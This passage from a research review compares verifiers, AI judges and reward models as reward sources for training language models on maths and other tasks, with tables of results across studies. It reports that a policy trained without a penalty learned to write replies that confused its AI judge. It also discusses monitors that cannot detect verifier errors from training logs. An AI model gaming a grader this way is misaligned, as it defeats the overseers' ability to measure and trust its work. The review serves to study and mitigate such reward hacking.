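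The verifier gives the same reward to a right answer and to a wrong one that it accepts, so the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients recorded during training would be the same whether $q$ were 0 or 0.3. A monitor that uses only this record can't tell the two cases apart, however much data it has. The proof assumes a fixed verifier and rules out only guarantees that hold for every possible pattern of errors. Methods that use other information about the errors could still work.

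Checking a random sample of accepted answers against the truth gives an estimate of $q$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If 30 of 300 sampled answers are wrong, $q$ is about 10%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. The paper also uses such checks to correct training, and reports that the correction reduced accepted errors and increased correctness in a language model. The proof implies that, in a comparison of reward sources, plotting each arm's own reward can't show which arm is better, even with perfect logs.

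### Rules and judges on the same maths problems

Few papers test one method on several types of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on reward models, rule-based verifiers and an AI judge. The method penalizes the size of the gradient, which steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. Such policies should be less likely to depend on a narrow flaw in the reward.

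The paper tested both the verifier and the judge on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but tested the reward models only on other tasks. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that saw the true answer and graded each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on the test problems after training. The smaller policy's figures are averages over three seeds.

| Training method | 0.5-billion policy: verifier / judge | 1.5-billion policy: verifier / judge |
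|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1 / 20.7 | 72.9 / 1.9 |
| Drift penalty | 44.2 / 24.2 | 72.4 / 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 / 41.0 | 75.7 / 67.8 |

For the larger policy, the verifier leads the judge by 71 points without a penalty, 17 with a drift penalty and 8 with the gradient penalty. The judge's disadvantage depends far more on the training method than on anything a fixed accuracy test would measure. Trained on the judge's rewards without a penalty, the larger policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% because it learned to write replies that confused the judge. A study that trained a policy on a judge's rewards with the usual method for verifiers, which often has no drift penalty, would find AI feedback almost useless on this task.

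The verifier's lead also reflects differences other than the source of the reward. Unlike a pass-or-fail check, a 1-to-5 grade can favor one wrong answer over another. The judge was also very small. The smaller policy's accuracy improved with stronger judges, and a weaker judge with the gradient penalty matched a stronger one without it.

The paper's reward models learned from labels made by other models. A larger reward model chose between answers for summaries, and GPT-4.1 nano did so for general instructions. These two labelers also evaluated the trained policies. The paper tests all three types of reward, but it doesn't compare them on a single task, and it has no human arm.

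### The studies side by side

The table leaves out *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, which compares training with and without checks of accepted answers.

| Study | Task | Runs per condition | Measure of the truth | Largest remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Vance | Short factual questions | 1–6 | Answer key or a check by Sonnet | Sonnet is also one of the graders; large spread between runs |
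| Arunkumar and colleagues | Explaining access decisions | 1–2 in the original set | Exact program | One run with the judge, which only read the citations |
| Li and colleagues | Multiplication | 10 | Exact program | Tiny policy and planted errors |
| Lyu and colleagues | Maths | 3 | Rule-based check hidden from the policy | Bad replies planted before training |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Grade-school maths | 3 for the small policy, 1 for the large one | Answer key | Very small judge; different reward scales |

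None of the six studies describes a policy trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues trained on human and AI labels but had no verifier. Yin and colleagues compared a verifier with a reward model built from preferences that people and AI systems had curated together, so neither arm isolates human judgment. Combining the two experiments wouldn't supply the missing comparison, because Lee and colleagues used summaries and dialogue, Yin and colleagues used mainly maths and science questions, and the two experiments started from different models.
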